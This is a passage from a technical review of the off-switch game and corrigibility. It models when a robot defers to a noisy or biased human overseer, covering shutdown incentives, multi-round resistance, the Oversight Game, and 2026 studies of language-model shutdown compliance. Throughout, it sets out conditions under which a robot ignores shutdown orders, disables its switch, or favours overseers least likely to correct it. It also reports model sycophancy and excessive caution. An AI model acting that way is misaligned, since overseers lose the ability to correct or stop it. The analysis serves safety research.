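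This seems a better remedy than raising σ to 4.5, which would also have protected the parent's switch but would have made the car's estimate of every ordinary journey less precise. It still relies on the designers to put enough probability on faults they may not have imagined, which is close to what Carey doubts they can do. It also relies on the Boltzmann assumption that H almost never misses a disaster.

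### Five numbers for any belief and any pattern of errors

Wängberg and colleagues object that Gaussian beliefs and Boltzmann choices are often unnatural assumptions, and set out to replace both. In their version of the game, chance determines before R moves whether U is positive or negative and whether H is rational or "anti-rational", meaning that she minimises her own utility. They model the game this way because in game theory every player must maximise something.

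R's best choice then depends on five statistics:

- the probability that U is at least 0
- the average benefit when it is, and the average harm when it isn't
- the probability that H chooses correctly in each of those two cases

The condition they print for preferring to act (their Corollary 10) can't be right. It requires the sum of two terms to be positive, but neither term can ever be positive, so R would never act. The correct condition follows from what happens when H presses the switch. A wrong press throws away a benefit and a right one averts a harm, so acting beats deferring when

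P(U ≥ 0) · P(error | U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0] > P(U < 0) · P(correct | U < 0) · E[|U| | U < 0]

The comparison with self-shutdown depends on the actions that H allows. Self-shutdown beats deferring when the harm she lets through exceeds the benefit she lets through:

P(U < 0) · P(error | U < 0) · E[|U| | U < 0] > P(U ≥ 0) · P(correct | U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0]

R strictly prefers deferring when both inequalities are reversed. For the booking worth +10 or −10, the first condition becomes 9(1 − q) > q, so acting is better than deferring when q is below 0.9, as before.

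In the running example, the expected benefit from good actions is 1.083 and the expected harm from bad ones is 0.083, a ratio of 13 to 1. So H is worth asking only if the share of harmful actions she stops is more than 13 times the share of good actions she blocks.

Like the value formula, these conditions are exact only if H's chance of error depends solely on the sign of U. At the Boltzmann threshold of β = 0.5, for example, Δ is zero, but plain error rates give −0.086. Weighting each of H's decisions by its stake corrects this. The 13% of good actions she blocks carry only 6% of the benefit, and the 71% of harmful actions she stops carry 82% of the harm. With the weighted percentages, the conditions are exact for any belief and any H, but this saves no work because finding those percentages takes the same averages over R's belief as calculating Δ directly.

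### A fixed error rate

If H makes the wrong choice with the same probability whatever the stake, no weighting is needed. R defers when her accuracy exceeds the expected benefit divided by the sum of the expected benefit and the expected harm. For Gaussian beliefs with positive μ, this gives:

| μ/σ | R's probability that the action is good | Accuracy H needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 77.9% |
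| 1 | 84.1% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.6% |

H has to be right more often than R's best guess because her mistakes are worse on average. R's guess is wrong mostly when the stakes are small, since a Gaussian belief makes small gains and small losses almost equally likely. An H who presses the wrong button 5% of the time does so just as often when the stakes are large. In the running example, she may err in at most 7.1% of decisions, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.14 for the ε-greedy humans in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

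The required accuracy depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so R has no extra incentive to ask H about larger decisions, unlike when H is Boltzmann-rational with a fixed β.

A fixed error rate also removes the dip described earlier, in which a little uncertainty made deferring to a Boltzmann-rational H less attractive. If H errs with probability e and h is the harm a rational H would avert, then for positive μ

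Δ = (1 − 2e)h − eμ

Since h grows with σ, Δ rises steadily with R's uncertainty as long as H is right more than half the time.

### False alarms and missed alarms

H may also be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. Take two operators overseeing the robot in the running example. The cautious one stops every harmful action but also blocks 10% of good ones. The complacent one never blocks a good action but lets half of the harmful ones through. Their error rates don't depend on the stake.

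Compared with acting at once, asking the cautious operator averts 0.083 of harm but loses 0.108 of benefit, so R bypasses her. Asking the complacent operator averts 0.042 of harm and loses no benefit, so R defers to her. Most people would presumably rather have the cautious operator guard an off switch. R prefers the complacent one because it already expects the action to be beneficial and would otherwise take it, so when she misses a harmful action, R is no worse off than if it hadn't asked. The preference reverses for a robot with μ = −1, which would rather switch itself off than ask an operator who lets harmful actions through.

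The same asymmetry appears when H is biased. In the running example, consulting an H who undervalues every action by 2 gives a Δ of −0.60, which is worse than consulting a coin. R would still defer if she undervalued actions by less than about 0.70. If she instead overvalued every action by 2, Δ would be only 0.003. Δ stays positive however much she overvalues actions, because she then presses the switch only when the action is harmful.

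A robot that is optimistic about its proposed action will thus accept oversight from someone who rarely objects and avoid someone who objects too readily. R is still maximising H's utility by its own estimate, but if that estimate is too optimistic, R will tend to keep the overseers who are least likely to correct it.

### Normally distributed noise

Benavoli and colleagues call the anti-rational human artificial and counterintuitive. The arithmetic still holds, because mixing a maximiser and a minimiser reproduces any error rate when there are two options. The criticism is stronger against the model as a description of human behaviour. Someone who minimised her utility would choose a catastrophe as readily as a slightly worse hotel, and none of Wängberg and colleagues' five statistics makes the catastrophe less likely.

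Their own model uses normally distributed noise, as Thurstone's does. Write τ for the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two options, and S for √(σ² + τ²). If R's belief is Gaussian and switching off is worth 0, their expression for the value of deferring leads to

Δ = (σ²/S)φ(μ/S) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/S)

When τ is 0, S equals σ and the formula for Δ reduces to the earlier one for a rational H. Unlike the Boltzmann rule, normal noise gives a closed form for Δ, but the threshold no longer has a simple formula. Numerical solutions show that R is indifferent when τ is about 0.8 to 1 times σ²/|μ|, and this multiplier is higher for more confident robots.

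In the running example, the threshold is τ ≈ 0.88. At this threshold, H is right 87% of the time when the stake is 1, compared with 88% for a Boltzmann-rational H at her own threshold. The two kinds of noise have very different error rates at extreme stakes, but this hardly affects Δ because R's Gaussian belief in the running example gives those stakes very little probability.

A noise of 0.88 in the difference between the two options means a noise of 0.62 in each, because the variances of independent errors add. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's off-switch paper leaves out this conversion in its formula for H's choice probabilities, but their *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes the factor of √2.

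### Learning the utility from stated preferences

Benavoli and colleagues also criticise the earlier game-theoretic version because R never learns anything about what H wants. In their game, H first states her preferences between pairs of options. R uses them to estimate her utility function and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing.

One of their examples concerns the amount of butter in a risotto. H has a favourite amount, but R sees only her comparisons, such as a preference for 6.5 units over 3.5. R starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves, and gives more weight to the curves that fit her answers. R's resulting belief about the utilities of any two recipes is approximately Gaussian. When R decides whether to defer, U is the utility of its new recipe minus that of H's current one, so σ measures R's uncertainty about that difference.

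That uncertainty can be small even if R knows little about either recipe. R may have little idea how much H enjoys risotto, for example, but be fairly sure that she would like more butter in it. Suppose that R's estimate of each recipe has a standard deviation of 2, and that the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the recipes are similar. The variance of the difference is then 4 + 4 − 7.2 = 0.8, so σ is only about 0.9.

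The threshold also depends on how much H prefers one option to the other, but error-free comparisons reveal only which one H prefers. As the paper points out, any other utility function that ranks the recipes in the same order fits those comparisons equally well. R must therefore estimate the stakes partly from its prior. The model also assumes that both players know that prior and H's noise level.

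Benavoli and colleagues tested the model in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random and generated 30 preferences from it, with a noise of 1 in each option. R then estimated the utility function in one of four ways and chose what to do. One method kept only the most probable function, much as an ordinary neural network produces a single prediction. Two approximated R's remaining uncertainty with a Gaussian, and the last represented it by random sampling instead.

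The robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred. The other three made broadly similar decisions, and the one that used sampling came closest to the best possible decisions. The authors conclude that "it is better to be approximately Bayesian" than to ignore uncertainty.

The first result was inevitable, because a robot that keeps only one estimate behaves as if it were certain of U, and Corollary 1 of the original paper rules out deferring to a noisy H in that case. The results for the other three robots are more informative, because they suggest that a fairly crude measure of uncertainty is good enough. The warning against neural networks applies to those that output only point predictions. It would not apply to a network that also output a measure of its uncertainty, although such a network would still defer only when its uncertainty was large enough given H's level of noise.

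The later paper by Benavoli and colleagues also considers how R should choose what to propose. Under one strategy, which they call "corporate", R proposes whatever H is most likely to approve. Oddly, this can lead R to choose an action that, by the threshold, it does better to carry out without asking her. Suppose that H has τ = 0.6 and R can propose either of two actions with μ = 1, one with σ = 1 and the other with σ = 0.5. H would approve the first 80% of the time and the second 90% of the time, so a corporate R picks the second. But compared with acting without asking, asking about the second loses 0.044 on average, while asking about the first gains 0.041. Their "natural" strategy, which looks for the largest expected improvement over H's current option, picks the first action, and R then asks.

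### Options too close to tell apart

Benavoli and colleagues consider an H who makes no random errors but can't distinguish options whose utilities differ by less than some limit. She always chooses correctly when the difference is above the limit and declines to choose when it is below. If she declines, the payoff from deferring is a pair of values, one for each option, both reduced by a small penalty for indecision. R can cautiously defer only if the lower value is at least as good as its best alternative, or generously defer if the higher value is.

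The authors again conclude that a robot facing such an H will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about U, but their proposition supports a slightly weaker claim. If R is certain of U and the stake is above the limit, H always chooses correctly, so deferring ties with R's best alternative. With Boltzmann or normal noise, deferring would be strictly worse for an R that is certain of U, however high the stake.

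In the original game H can only allow the action or press the switch, so an H who can't tell the options apart might flip a coin. In the running example, R would then defer as long as H's limit was below about 0.84. The table compares this kind of error with the others for the same belief, and shows how often H is right overall when R is indifferent.

| How H errs | Threshold | H's overall accuracy |
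|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate | 7.1% of decisions | 93% |
| Boltzmann-rational | β = 0.5 | 84% |
| Normal noise | τ = 0.88 | 84% |
| Coin flip between close options | limit of 0.84 | 80% |
| Undervalues every action | by 0.70 | 78% |

R tolerates about three times as many mistakes from the biased H in the last row as from the H in the first row. The biased H makes mistakes only on good actions worth less than 0.70, so each mistake loses little value.

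Some of these mistakes happen because H is forced to choose. The later paper by Benavoli and colleagues compares an H who may decline to choose with an H who has normally distributed noise, and suggests that the noise can represent what happens when the first H has to choose anyway. If the off switch had a third option, "I can't tell", R could treat those cases differently from a considered refusal.

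The same paper describes a more persistent form of indecision. H may care about several things that she can't reduce to a single scale, such as a hotel's price and how quiet it is. If she has to choose between a cheaper hotel and a quieter one, and neither is better for her overall, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function would treat those reversals as noise, even though she has made no mistake. It would then overestimate how noisy her judgement is, and might stop consulting her about hotels that differ in only one respect, which she could compare perfectly well.

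## When the robot does not know how noisy the human is

The noise threshold is only useful to a robot that knows β. A real booking assistant would have a rough idea of how careful its user is, and would have to decide from that whether to ask her. (Figures without a named source follow from the model.)

### Averaging over the possible humans

Suppose that R's beliefs about β and U are independent, so that finding out how noisy H is would tell R nothing about the action. Acting is still worth μ and self-shutdown is still worth 0. Deferring is worth the average of what it would be worth at each possible β. So if Δ(β) is the incentive R would have if it knew β, its actual incentive is

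Δ = E[Δ(β)]

where the average runs over R's belief about β. Taking the mean of β first and calculating Δ once is quicker, but it generally gives the wrong answer because Δ does not fall in a straight line as β rises. The table compares the two methods in the running example.

| R's belief about β | Mean β | Δ at the mean β | Correct Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | −0.021 |
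| 0.25 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 1.2 | −0.17 | +0.008 |
| 0.25 (90%) or a coin flip (10%) | infinite | −0.5 | +0.003 |

In the first row, Δ is 0.083 if H is a perfect judge and −0.125 if she has β = 1. The average is −0.021, so R should act, even though the mean of β is 0.5, exactly at the threshold. If H is equally likely to be either type, she is right 81% of the time at a stake of 0.5, compared with 73% if she certainly has β = 0.5. At a stake of 2, the figures are 94% and 98%. Uncertainty about β therefore improves the judgement R can expect on small decisions and worsens it on large ones, and here the loss on large decisions is greater than the gain on small ones.

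In the other two rows, R should defer, but it would act if it relied on the mean of β. Even a small chance that H is extremely noisy raises that mean a lot. It has much less effect on Δ, because Δ cannot fall below −0.5 in the running example, however noisy H is. R would keep deferring until the chance that H chooses at random reached about 10.5%.

The averaging rule fails if β and U are linked. The complacent operator from the previous section is always right about good actions but in effect flips a coin over harmful ones, and asking her gains 0.042. If R knew only that she judges perfectly 84% of the time and flips a coin otherwise, and treated her noise as independent of U, it would calculate a Δ of −0.009 and act without asking.

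### The price of misjudging β

Suppose H has a β of either 0.25 or 1. If R takes a β = 1 human for the careful one, it defers and loses 0.125 compared with acting. If R takes the careful one for the noisy one, it acts and gives up 0.059. The first mistake costs about twice as much, so R should defer only if the probability that she is careful is at least

0.125/(0.125 + 0.059) ≈ 68%

Using the mean of β happens to do almost as well here. The mean drops below 0.5 once the probability passes 67%.

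Whether R can lose more by wrongly trusting H or by wrongly overruling H depends on σ. In the running example, where σ = 1, R can lose at most 0.5 by trusting an H who chooses at random, and at most 0.083 by overruling an H who is rational. If σ were 3, the first limit would still be 0.5, but the second would be 0.76.

These loss estimates also assume that R's belief about U is accurate. If it is not, the estimates can be far off, as the example of the self-driving car with failing brakes shows.

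### Why choices alone do not reveal β

R cannot learn β from H's choices alone, because the Boltzmann rule depends on U and β only through the ratio U/β. An H who allows a booking 73% of the time might value it at 1 with β = 1, or at 10 with β = 10. Multiplying β and all her utilities by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so R cannot tell these cases apart however long it watches.

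This ambiguity does not change R's decision about whether to defer if everything R knows about U comes from H's choices. Doubling the scale then doubles μ, σ and β together, so Δ also doubles and keeps its sign. The ambiguity does matter when R gets its scale for U from somewhere else, such as a prior about what hotels are worth. It also matters if designers add a fixed penalty for disabling the switch, since the penalty would not double with the rest.

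R could determine the scale of β from H's choices when the stake is known. If two offers for the same room differ only by $10 in price and H picks the more expensive one 27% of the time, her β is about $10. R can use that value for other decisions if her noise is the same in them.

Even with known stakes, R needs several observations of H before it defers. Suppose R starts with even odds between a careful H (β = 0.25) and a noisy H (β = 1), and tests H on decisions with a stake of 1. The careful H gets 1.8% of these wrong and the noisy H 27%. Three correct answers in a row would raise the probability that H is careful above the 68% R needs to defer. But a mistake is 15 times as likely to come from the noisy H, and after a single one R would need twelve correct answers before it deferred.

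A less noisy H does not necessarily tell R more. R can learn only the sign of U from a rational H's answers, but it can also learn something about the size of U/β from how often a noisy H errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit for a robot that infers a person's goal from her actions. If every action that is best for her goal is also best for some other goal, the robot never becomes certain of her goal, even if she is perfectly rational.

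### Robots that act on the wrong β

Milli and colleagues studied a robot with a wrong value of β as part of their work on obedience. In their game, H's utility is a weighted sum of an action's features, and the robot has to infer the weights from her orders. They compare two ways of inferring the weights:

- The maximum-likelihood robot uses whichever weights make H's orders most probable. It has no prior.
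- The optimal robot starts from a prior, updates it on her orders and uses the average of the resulting belief.

The maximum-likelihood robot provably takes the same actions whatever noise level β it assumes. H's orders depend only on the weights divided by β, so assuming a β three times too large makes every estimated weight three times too large, and the best action stays the best. The optimal robot's actions can change with the assumed β because its prior fixes the scale of the weights. H's orders outweigh the prior if the robot assumes a very low β, and the prior outweighs her orders if it assumes a very high one.

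The running example shows the difference if R can decide what to do after hearing H's answer. By the earlier calculation, an optimal robot would obey a press if it believed β was 0.25 and ignore it if it believed β was 1. A maximum-likelihood robot would obey in both cases, because a press is more likely when U is negative than when it is positive, at any finite β.

Milli and colleagues suggest that this is why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method that in effect sets β to 1, works well in practice. They also see it as a reason to prefer the approximate robot to the optimal one. How much value the optimal robot loses with a wrong β is still an open question. Their evidence on this point is a proof, and their simulations, which use ten actions, ten features and β = 2, test robots with the wrong features rather than a wrong β.

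The maximum-likelihood robot would do badly in the off-switch game. It keeps only one estimate of U, like the robot that never deferred in the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues. A wrong β leaves its decision unchanged only because it does not defer at any β above zero.

### Errors that the right β cannot repair

The robot in Carey's example has a sign error in its reward function, so it would not listen to H even if it knew her exact error rate.

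Carey also considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes the faulty robot comply, but it makes the sound robot shut down as well, so the game has no value for H. A subtler scheme, called utility indifference, gives the robot the same utility for shutting down as it would have expected from staying on. This works if getting around the off switch leaves the robot slightly worse off. If getting around it brings a small gain, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else, the robot avoids the switch and the game again has a negative expected value for every strategy of H.

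The same paper shows that the trial period Milli and colleagues proposed for detecting a bad model can miss one. Suppose H always orders the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the robot treat them as a single action, which it always carries out as the worse one. Her orders match its predictions perfectly, so the robot passes its own test. After the trial, it chooses the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders.

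Carey explains that the theorems supporting autonomy assume the robot has the correct posterior belief. A faulty robot's belief may never converge on the truth, so the robot can make H worse off by departing from her orders.

### Is a correct model of human error enough?

In the discussion under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one commenter argues that things are "mostly fine" with an irrational human as long as the robot knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior gives some probability to her true values. On this view, her errors do little harm unless the robot has a wrong model of them or of her values. A reply, apparently from one of the post's authors, says that eliminating all such modelling mistakes seems "categorically impossible" without fully simulating human minds. The replier would rather build systems that stay uncertain between several models of human behaviour, or that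 do not depend on such a model at all.

The commenter is right about the mathematics. If R has the correct β and a well-founded belief about U, its choice maximises H's expected utility, even when it bypasses her. "Fine" here means that she can expect good results, though she may still lose the ability to switch R off.

Averaging over β is a modest version of what the replier proposes, since R doesn't have to know the right value, only include it among the candidates. But R can also be wrong about what kind of human H is. Suppose H overvalues every action by 2, and R considers only Boltzmann-rational humans. R tests her on equal numbers of actions worth +1 and −1. She allows all of them, so she is right half the time. The β that fits best is therefore infinite, and R concludes that she chooses at random.

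In fact, she would stop any action worth less than −2. If R adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster worth −100 to its belief in the running example, asking her actually gains about 0.10. But R calculates that asking would lose 0.45, so it acts without her.

R could avoid this particular mistake by adding models of biased humans to its list. Another commenter describes including many different models as a standard remedy. This seems good enough for hotel bookings, where H errs often and R can learn from the errors. It is less reliable for decisions about shutdown, because R will have seen very few of H's choices in real emergencies and has to extrapolate from ordinary ones.

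### Ranking deference above the task

A designer who shares these doubts can take β out of the decision. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an assistant with five scores. In order of priority, they reward it for deferring to H, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. Only the last score contains U. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights chosen so that a gain in usefulness can never outweigh a loss in deference.

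The weights work as follows. Waiting for H earns +1 on the deference score, while acting or self-shutdown earns −1. If deference has weight α₁, the assistant gives up 2α₁ by not waiting. Write α₃, α₄ and α₅ for the weights on truth, low impact and usefulness, and B for the largest size the usefulness score can have in either direction. Those three scores together can offer the assistant at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ in compensation. Nayebi requires

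α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

so that the compensation always falls short. The assistant then waits for a human with any fixed probability of choosing rationally. In the running example, it would ask an H with β = 1 and accept the expected loss of 0.125. It would even ask an H who flips a coin, at a loss of 0.5.

This deals with the sign error in Carey's example. An error there would affect only the usefulness score, which cannot outweigh deference even when it is completely wrong. Nayebi's second theorem covers scores that the assistant has learned imperfectly, and it limits the probability of failure in proportion to the size of the errors. But if the sign error is in the deference score, that limit is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. The designers still have to get the deference score right, though it is much simpler than a full account of human values. In that respect the proposal resembles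 the small, verified shutdown module that Carey favors.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant, which defers to everyone, can still leave H worse off on average. To rule this out, the paper assumes that H is vigilant, meaning that she always presses the switch when, given what she knows, the action looks worse than switching off. It also assumes that switching off does no harm on average. A Boltzmann-rational H is not vigilant. If μ is −1 and β is 1, asking her is worth −0.125 and self-shutdown is worth 0, but the assistant still asks because shutting itself down would lower its deference score.

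The toddler in the self-driving car would also keep the off switch, at an expected loss of about 2.6 per journey. Someone other than the car would have to decide that the toddler is not its overseer. That seems reasonable, since the owner can decide in advance who may stop the car, and an error in the car's beliefs cannot then change that decision.

### Do language models defer less to people who make mistakes?

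As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model still accepts shutdown after being told that its overseer is error-prone. A model that reasoned like R would become less willing to defer as the overseer's stated error rate rose, and the more confident it was in its plan, the lower the error rate at which it would stop deferring. Several experiments have come close to testing parts of this.

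The closest study, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), gave seven language models 324 scenarios. In each one, the model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work or take over. The rules specify how the partner behaves and what each option costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%.

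Many of the errors came from excessive caution. In 32 scenarios from one part of the benchmark, testing a partner was not worth the price, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved later decisions. In another scenario, both of these models correctly chose a safer contract after a partner failed, but they bought more protection than they needed after both success and failure. Noticing how reliable a partner is and acting on it correctly are evidently separate skills. Supplying the correct probabilities, as Chu and Huang did in 24 of the scenarios, removed some errors and introduced new ones.

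These partners could not switch the model off. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) studied shutdown in *ShutdownMod* by inserting a request to stop into recordings of agents at work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models and varied the reason given for stopping. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm the request came from their operator. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers.

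In separate runs without the signature check, non-compliance was much higher for most models. On the command-line tasks, it rose from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B. The increase fits the off-switch game, in which R has less reason to respect a press that might come from anywhere. But doubting who sent a request is different from doubting the sender's judgement, and the agents may just have learned to distrust instructions of unknown origin. Their most common stated reasons were suspicion of the request and a wish to continue or finish the task, and an operator's poor judgement was not among the main categories.

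Other work suggests that models can defer to people for poor reasons. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changes 4–11% of answers, although the question gives no information about whether the answer was wrong. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) separates an adviser's label from the adviser's accuracy, and reports that models give more weight to human experts than to other language models. If a label changes deference when accuracy is the same, that would be a problem for any test that tells a model how reliable a person is, because the model might react to the tone of the description and ignore the error rate.

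*The Oversight Game* (2025) is closer in structure to the off-switch game. It trains one language model to choose between acting and asking, while another learns when to oversee it. Both players, including the one labelled "human", are versions of the same 30-billion-parameter model, so the paper does not test how such an agent would treat a real person's mistakes.

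## Costly questions, repeated rounds, private information and several robots

In the basic game, R puts one free question to an H who knows everything that matters, and no other robot takes part. Without these simplifications, R can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational H. (Figures without a named source again follow from the model.)

### When asking has a price

Suppose every question costs c, in the same units as U, because H has to stop what she is doing and think. R then defers only if Δ is at least c. In the running example, a cost of 0.059 lowers the noise threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, since R gains 0.059 by deferring to an H with β = 0.25. If the cost is above 0.083, R bypasses H even if she is a perfect judge.

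With a cost, R also no longer defers at every finite β when μ = 0. If σ = 1, asking an H with β = 10 gains only 0.025, so a cost of 0.03 stops R from asking. Even with a rational H, Δ is never more than about 0.4σ, so a robot whose σ is less than about 2.5 times the cost never asks.

Benavoli and colleagues add a communication cost, which grows with message length, to their signalling game, in which H first sends R a list of her preferences. H has already sent the list when R decides, so only the cost of the one extra message that deferring requires affects the decision. R defers if the expected gain from deferring covers that cost. If R is certain of H's utility, it never defers, even to a rational H, because the cost breaks what would otherwise be a tie between deferring and not deferring.

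Preferences alone don't fix a scale for utility, so Benavoli and colleagues set the cost of a message at some fraction of the size of H's utility from the status quo. The result therefore depends on where the scale has its zero. If the fraction is 5% and R knows that H's usual risotto is worth 2 to her, a message costs 0.1, and an R with the running example's beliefs about a new recipe won't ask. Subtracting 1 from the utility of every recipe changes none of her preferences, but it lowers the cost of a message to 0.05, and R then asks a rational H. It would be safer to set the cost of H's time directly and to measure the stakes in the same units.

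Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an H who values the off switch should not penalise messages to R. But H's time has value even if R's payoff doesn't include it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion only after asking whether it should shut off. Such a robot would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

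The loss from asking a question matters more as the actions get smaller. If R splits the action of the running example into ten equal steps, asking a rational H about one step gains only 0.008, but she may need almost as long to answer. Combining questions makes the loss matter less. Take the four bookings at one hotel from earlier, which H will either all like or all dislike, and suppose each question loses 0.1. Asking a rational H about each booking separately isn't worthwhile, because each question gains only 0.083. Asking once about all four gains 0.33, or 0.23 after subtracting the loss.

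### Why a robot with a future resists shutdown

In a one-round game, a robot that switches off gives up only the action H has just rejected. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to many rounds. In each round, R can act, propose something, skip the round or shut down. Shutting down ends the game, and H cannot force R to obey.

The post's example has 100 rounds and two possible actions. R proposes the first action, and H tells it to shut off. R correctly concludes that the first action is harmful, but it learns nothing about the second. R's best policy is to ignore the order, stay idle until the next round and then propose the second action.

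The incentive can be large even if R believes the second action is probably harmful. Suppose R's belief about it has μ = −1 and σ = 1. A rational H would approve the action with a probability of 16%, and an approved action would be worth 0.525 per round on average. If R repeats an approved action until the game ends, staying on is worth 99 × 0.083 ≈ 8.2, while obeying is worth 0.

The problem arises partly because H has only two answers, so "off" can mean either "not this action" or "stop altogether". The post proposes a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. A rational H who knows that the second action is good would say "wait". If she orders a shutdown instead, R can infer that nothing it could still do is worth doing, so it loses nothing by obeying.

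This repair relies on H using the buttons correctly. Suppose R is more optimistic about the second action, with μ = 1 and σ = 1, and H confuses "wait" with "off" 10% of the time. After a shutdown order, R still assigns a 37% probability to the second action being good. Staying on to ask about it, with the same 10% chance of a wrong answer, is worth about 39 over the remaining rounds. R therefore ignores the order, and its gain from doing so increases with the length of the game.

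### Judging long plans

The post also treats a repeated game as a single decision about a long plan, which may include instructions such as "ask again in round 3 and shut off if told to". H approves or rejects the whole plan. The post's example of human error is an H who approves good plans 90% of the time and wrongly orders a shutdown the other 10%. This H is much like the cautious operator from earlier, whom R bypasses in the running example.

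Longer plans probably make H noisier, but they also raise β*, as with the bundled bookings. For a plan that repeats one action for 100 rounds, H's β would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel out the rise in β*. The post gives no measurements of how fast β grows.

One difficulty with having R ask only about small steps, as the post suggests, is deciding what counts as a step. According to a reply to a critic in the discussion below the post, "make paperclips" could be one action, but so could running a paperclip factory or bending a piece of wire. Smaller steps also mean more questions, so if each question carries a penalty, R will sometimes act without asking.

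Even so, the post suggests that these failures may be mild. Its disobedient robots mostly pause, look for more information or fall back on something cautious, and they are unlikely to carry out the plan that H has just rejected. This is true of the 100-round robot with a rational H, but the argument is much less reassuring when H is noisy, because R can conclude that the rejection was a mistake.

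Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that R might disable its switch, learn about U elsewhere and then decide. Costly questions and repeated play both strengthen this warning. If asking a rational H reduces the payoff by 0.05, an equally reliable source without that reduction is better by 0.05. A longer game gives R more such sources, since it can watch H between rounds or see how its earlier actions turned out. Disabling the switch also lets R play all the later rounds, because H can no longer turn it off.

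### When the robot knows something the human does not

In the basic game, only H has private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives R some as well. H and R each see only part of the situation, and H makes the best choice she can with what she sees.

One of its examples is about deleting files. H's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. R has received code that works on only one version, and only R knows whether it is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

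| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose R always asks. An H with version 1.0 faces either +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she says no. An H with version 2.0 faces either −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she says yes. The expected payoff is 1.

R can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. H's answers stay the same, but the version 1.0 user with legacy code now gets the +3 that she would have refused. The expected payoff rises to 1.75, and no other pair of policies achieves as much.

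Calculating Δ separately for what R sees makes the reason clear:

- With legacy code, acting is worth 1 on average. Asking is worth −0.5, because H blocks the +3 and allows the −1. Δ is −1.5.
- With modern code, acting is worth 0 and asking is worth 2.5, because H blocks the −5 and allows the +5. Δ is 2.5.

No value of β describes this H. If R always asks, she is wrong every time the stake is 1 or 3 and right every time it is 5, whereas a Boltzmann-rational H is never wrong more than half the time at any stake. Her mistakes also follow from what R can see, so R knows in advance which questions she will get wrong. Most importantly, more information would prevent her mistakes, but it would not prevent mistakes caused by noise. If R could tell her which kind of code it had, she would decide perfectly and the expected payoff would be 2.

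The paper calls R's observation redundant if it adds nothing about the situation to what H already sees. In general, when R's observation is redundant, some best policy has R always defer, even if H is far from knowing everything. When H's observation is redundant instead, some best policy has R never defer. In the original off-switch game, R's observation is redundant because H sees U itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that making H better informed or R less informed can make R defer less, though one might expect the opposite. Adding a limited channel for messages between them can also have this effect. The file game contains a mild example. If H doesn't know her version, her best policy is to approve everything, which is worth 0.5 on average. R can't do better than 0.5 alone, so it loses nothing by always asking. Once H learns her version, the best policy has R run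 legacy code without asking. R then asks less often, and only when her answer helps.

### When oversight takes attention

*The Oversight Game* replaces H's random errors with limited attention. In each round, an existing AI system proposes an action. R chooses whether to act on it or ask, and at the same time H chooses whether to trust R or oversee it. H can correct the action or shut R down only if R asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

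The designers list the unsafe actions in each situation, and R's uncertainty about what H wants is not a factor. R and H share a reward that subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, these were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the harm, asking and overseeing together are worthwhile in a single round when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

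But neither player gains anything by being attentive when the other is not. The table gives the reward for one round in which the proposed action is certainly unsafe.

| | H trusts | H oversees |
|---|---|---|
| R acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| R asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is stable because neither player would gain by changing policy alone, but the outcome in which R acts, H trusts and the harm happens is stable for the same reason. The paper's second theorem guarantees that a safe policy with the least possible oversight exists and that neither player can reduce the oversight further without risking harm. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two learners will find this policy.

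In the experiments, the players did find safe policies. The first experiment used a small grid world with lava on the efficient routes. H knew how to avoid lava but not where the goal was, so her corrections were random safe moves. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training steps, and both players intervened about 28% of the time by the end. The second used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tools such as smart locks and trading accounts. Two fine-tuned language models played R and H. R asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% of the time at safe ones.

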